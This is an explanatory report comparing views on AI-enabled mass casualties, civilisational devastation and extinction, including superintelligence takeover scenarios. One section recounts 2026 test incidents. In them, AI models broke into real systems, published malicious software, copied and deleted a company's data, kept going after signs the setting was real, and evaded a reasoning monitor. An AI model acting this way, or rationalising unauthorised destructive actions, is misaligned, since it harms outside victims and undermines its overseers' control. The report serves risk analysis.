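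The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank that Manhattan Project scientists founded in 1945, calls this general outlook the "autonomous power" view in *Converging Risks* (2026). People who hold it may also worry about terrorists and accidents, but consider these far less pressing than AI systems that seek power for themselves.

A good reason to treat extinction separately is that it requires killing everyone. An attack that killed 99.99% of the world's 8 billion people would leave 800,000 alive, some of them in places the attacker had never heard of. A weapon released once can't search for them, and the people who released it may be dead. A superintelligence with its own factories and machines could keep looking for survivors and adapt to whatever they did.

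Supporters of the capability argument can reply that some weapons might not require a sustained attack. *AI and Cheap Weapons* cites mirror life, hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of natural ones. Many immune systems might fail to recognise mirror bacteria, which could spread among plants and animals as well as people. Scientists who assessed the danger recommended in 2024 that nobody create them. If AI with narrow superhuman ability helped someone do so, extinction might be possible without superintelligence. It is uncertain whether anyone could make such an organism or whether it would kill everyone. Very few people would want to make one, since it would threaten them too.

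A sceptic can also question the path to superintelligence. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the autonomous power view relies partly on rapid progress in fields such as software engineering, and partly on philosophical reasoning about how goal-directed systems tend to behave. Fast progress makes superintelligence more plausible, but doesn't show what goals it would have. Even if superintelligence is the greater danger, misuse could cause a disaster first.

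### Matching the harm to the ability

The table shows what each position implies for the three sizes of harm used in this report. Some cells are inferences, because few of these writers discuss all three.

| Position | Mass casualties | Civilisational devastation | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability is enough | A small group with human-level help | A small group or state with a self-spreading weapon, perhaps designed with narrow superhuman AI | Someone willing to die, with a weapon unlike any that exists |
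| Human-level AIs in huge numbers | Some of the AIs, or people using them | Hundreds of millions of AIs that coordinate against humanity | The same AIs, if they choose to kill and not merely to contain |
| Institutions can contain the danger | People who attack poorly defended targets | People or states, if resilience fails badly | Not part of the expected outcome |
| Extinction needs superintelligence | People using AI much like today's | People or AI, perhaps without superintelligence | A superintelligence with goals that nobody intended |

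The positions differ least in the first column. None of them implies that AI has to surpass humanity before it can help somebody kill thousands of people. They differ over how likely such an attack is, which is a factual question about uplift, motives and defences. Uplift studies and field data on software can answer different parts of it, although we can learn little about hospitals from the early gains at large software companies.

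In the second column, much depends on whether a small group could make something that spreads by itself and that defenders couldn't contain. *AI and Cheap Weapons* and Narayanan and Kapoor agree that powerful models will spread, but they differ on how governments should respond. The essay concludes that governments should restrict releases early, while Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that restrictions would delay the spread by at most a few months and that governments should use that time to prepare. Which policy is better depends on whether a few months is long enough, and it may be long enough to fix a web browser but not to develop a vaccine.

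The third column contains a factual dispute about whether superintelligence is likely soon and whether it would turn against people, and a dispute about priorities, which depends on how much value people place on avoiding extinction. The factual questions are hard to answer.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI-assisted attack killing a million people has a 50% chance of happening and extinction has a 1% chance. The expected deaths are 500,000 from the attack and 80 million from extinction. Anyone who accepts these probabilities and cares only about expected deaths should worry more about extinction. If the chance of extinction were one in 100,000, its expected deaths would fall to 80,000, and the attack would be the greater worry. But someone who also counts the generations that would never be born could still put extinction first.

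Karnofsky openly makes a choice of this kind. He considers civilisation fairly robust because it survived two world wars without coming close to collapse. He writes that if AI threatened only things like unemployment and propaganda, he would probably still be working to help people in poor countries. A public health official might accept all his facts and still spend her career preparing for an attack that kills thousands. So a person can consistently believe that misuse is the most likely cause of a mass-casualty event and superintelligence the most likely cause of extinction.

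The Federation of American Scientists adds that people in these debates often disagree about what they are studying. Fears of losing control of AI seem exaggerated if humans are the only actors, but if an AI system can be an actor too, looking only for malicious people misses part of the danger. Comparing AI to electricity also suggests a very different future from comparing it to an alien species.

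### Models that entered real systems by accident

An AI accident can happen without a terrorist or a hostile machine. In 2026, AI models from several companies entered real computer systems while developers were testing them. *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026) reports that "rogue agents" developed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into hundreds of company and government systems during the year. Meta and Google have confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests.

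Anthropic has disclosed four incidents involving its own models and concluded that they were not the rebellion the word "rogue" suggests. The incidents took place in seven test runs, each lasting between about 10 and 34 hours. One outside partner built all the tests. In each, the model was instructed to obtain a secret from a fictional target and told that it had no internet access. The partner's test environment was misconfigured, so the model was connected to the open internet. The usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off, as is standard in such tests.

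Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, and then entered a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records. An unreleased research model compromised one company's application after scanning about 9,000 possible targets, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). In the last incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

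In July, Anthropic described the first three cases as close to operational failures because the models had repeatedly said they believed they were in a simulation. In September it revised this view after rerunning parts of the tests with altered evidence. When researchers made it clearer that the surroundings were real, Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued the task recklessly and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, which it calls biased reasoning.

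Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the exercise covered it. When researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. The research model stopped once it realised that its surroundings were real, but it continued in most of the reruns, so stopping may have been luck.

Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the assigned task, worked with other AI systems or tried to conceal what they had done. It could not identify a single cause in their training. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. One monitoring system, which reads a model's written reasoning, missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to classify the situation as not real.

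These findings don't necessarily apply to Meta's or Google's models, which were trained and tested differently. A misconfigured test also doesn't explain every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model also took unauthorised actions.

None of these events required superintelligence. The models were highly skilled at one kind of work, could act for many hours without a person, and kept going when they should have stopped. The harm was also far below the smallest size in the table. A similar accident would have to affect something many lives depend on, such as a hospital network or a power grid in winter, to kill thousands of people. Civilisational devastation would probably require harm that spread by itself. NotPetya, a cyberattack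 in 2017, spread automatically far beyond its original target but caused nowhere near that much harm.

Both sides can find support in these incidents. Narayanan and Kapoor can argue that better-isolated tests and ordinary security would have prevented most of the damage, and Anthropic agrees that its four incidents would not have happened in properly isolated environments. Yudkowsky and Soares can point to a capable model ignoring what its makers would have wanted, but this is weak evidence for their larger claim because the model did not seek power or conceal its actions.

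The Federation of American Scientists describes two theories that make different predictions about such accidents. Normal accident theory predicts serious failures wherever parts interact in unexpected ways and trouble spreads faster than operators can diagnose it. High-reliability theory, based on organisations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, holds that constant vigilance and learning can keep dangerous work safe. Those organisations operate in controlled settings at a human pace, whereas AI developers work under competitive pressure and found some of the 2026 incidents months afterwards.

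### Ways to test the dispute

Some of these disagreements would be easier to settle if people said in advance what they expected. Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues (2026) try to do this for misuse in *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a failure has already happened and ask what led to it. The paper ends with nine falsifiable predictions about the first major AI-enabled terrorist attack using cyber, biological or chemical means.

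Stephen Casper told Pazzanese that the threshold for a major event is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. He thinks people can predict the kind of attack, since developers and government institutes already concentrate on biological, chemical and cyber risks. He also thinks they can predict the kind of model, and he expects a very large attack to involve either a leading closed model with poor safeguards or an open-weight model.

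The prediction about models is useful but fairly broad. It would fail if attackers used a closed model whose safeguards experts had judged strong. But after an attack, people might call any safeguards poor because they had failed, and then almost no closed model could count against the prediction. Rating the safeguards independently before any attack would avoid this problem.

It will also be hard to decide whether AI enabled an attack. More than a billion people use AI, so future attackers will often have used it for something, perhaps only to translate a message. A fair test would be whether the attack would have failed, or done much less damage, without AI. Investigators might judge this from the attacker's chatbot messages if a company had kept them. They would have less evidence if the attacker had run an open-weight model at home.

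The Belfer Center's threshold suits the smallest harms. The anthrax letters of 2001 caused too few casualties to reach it, though they would probably have qualified on cost, since the FBI put the damage at over $1 billion. NotPetya would also have qualified, at an estimated $10 billion or so. Bostrom's criterion of about 1.2 billion deaths is 24 million times the Belfer Center's 50. An attack just above the Belfer threshold would support the view that AI helps terrorists but provide almost no evidence on whether AI could end a civilisation.

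The Federation of American Scientists offers a model that covers larger harms too:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat means the actors and their intentions and capabilities, vulnerability means the weaknesses that let them succeed, and consequence means the resulting harm. As an invented example, suppose there are 20 serious attempts a year, one in 100 succeeds, and each success kills 1,000 people. The expected toll is 200 deaths a year. If AI doubled both the number of attempts and their chance of success, the toll would rise to 800. Defenders could bring it back to 200 by cutting the chance of success from one in 50 to one in 200.

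When the dispute is framed this way, each side has to say which factor it expects to change. Supporters of the capability argument expect AI to increase the threat by giving more people the means to attack. Narayanan and Kapoor want to reduce vulnerability and limit consequences. In the scenarios of Karnofsky and of Yudkowsky and Soares, AI systems themselves become the threat, and the consequence could be everyone's death.

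The federation warns that this formula is a rule of thumb, not a literal equation, because the factors affect each other. Attackers adapt when defenders protect one target, and weak oversight of a powerful AI is a vulnerability that could turn the AI into a threat. The product also doesn't show the size of individual disasters. A guaranteed loss of 8,000 lives gives the same result as a one-in-a-million chance of losing all 8 billion people, so people could agree on every number in the formula and still disagree about which is worse.

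Each position would therefore gain support from different evidence. The capability argument would be much stronger if a new laboratory trial found that current models made novices several times as likely to complete the whole sequence of tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor's view would gain support if attempted attacks increased for several years while the harm stayed flat. Signs that AI systems were coordinating or hiding their actions without instructions would support Karnofsky's scenario and, to some extent, that of Yudkowsky and Soares. Anthropic looked for such signs in its incidents and found none.

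The federation also recommends asking whether the evidence would arrive in time to change course. It probably would for attacks on the scale of the Belfer threshold, though the victims would already have suffered terribly. With extinction, people can learn only from earlier signs, and they would have to agree beforehand which ones are serious enough to act on.
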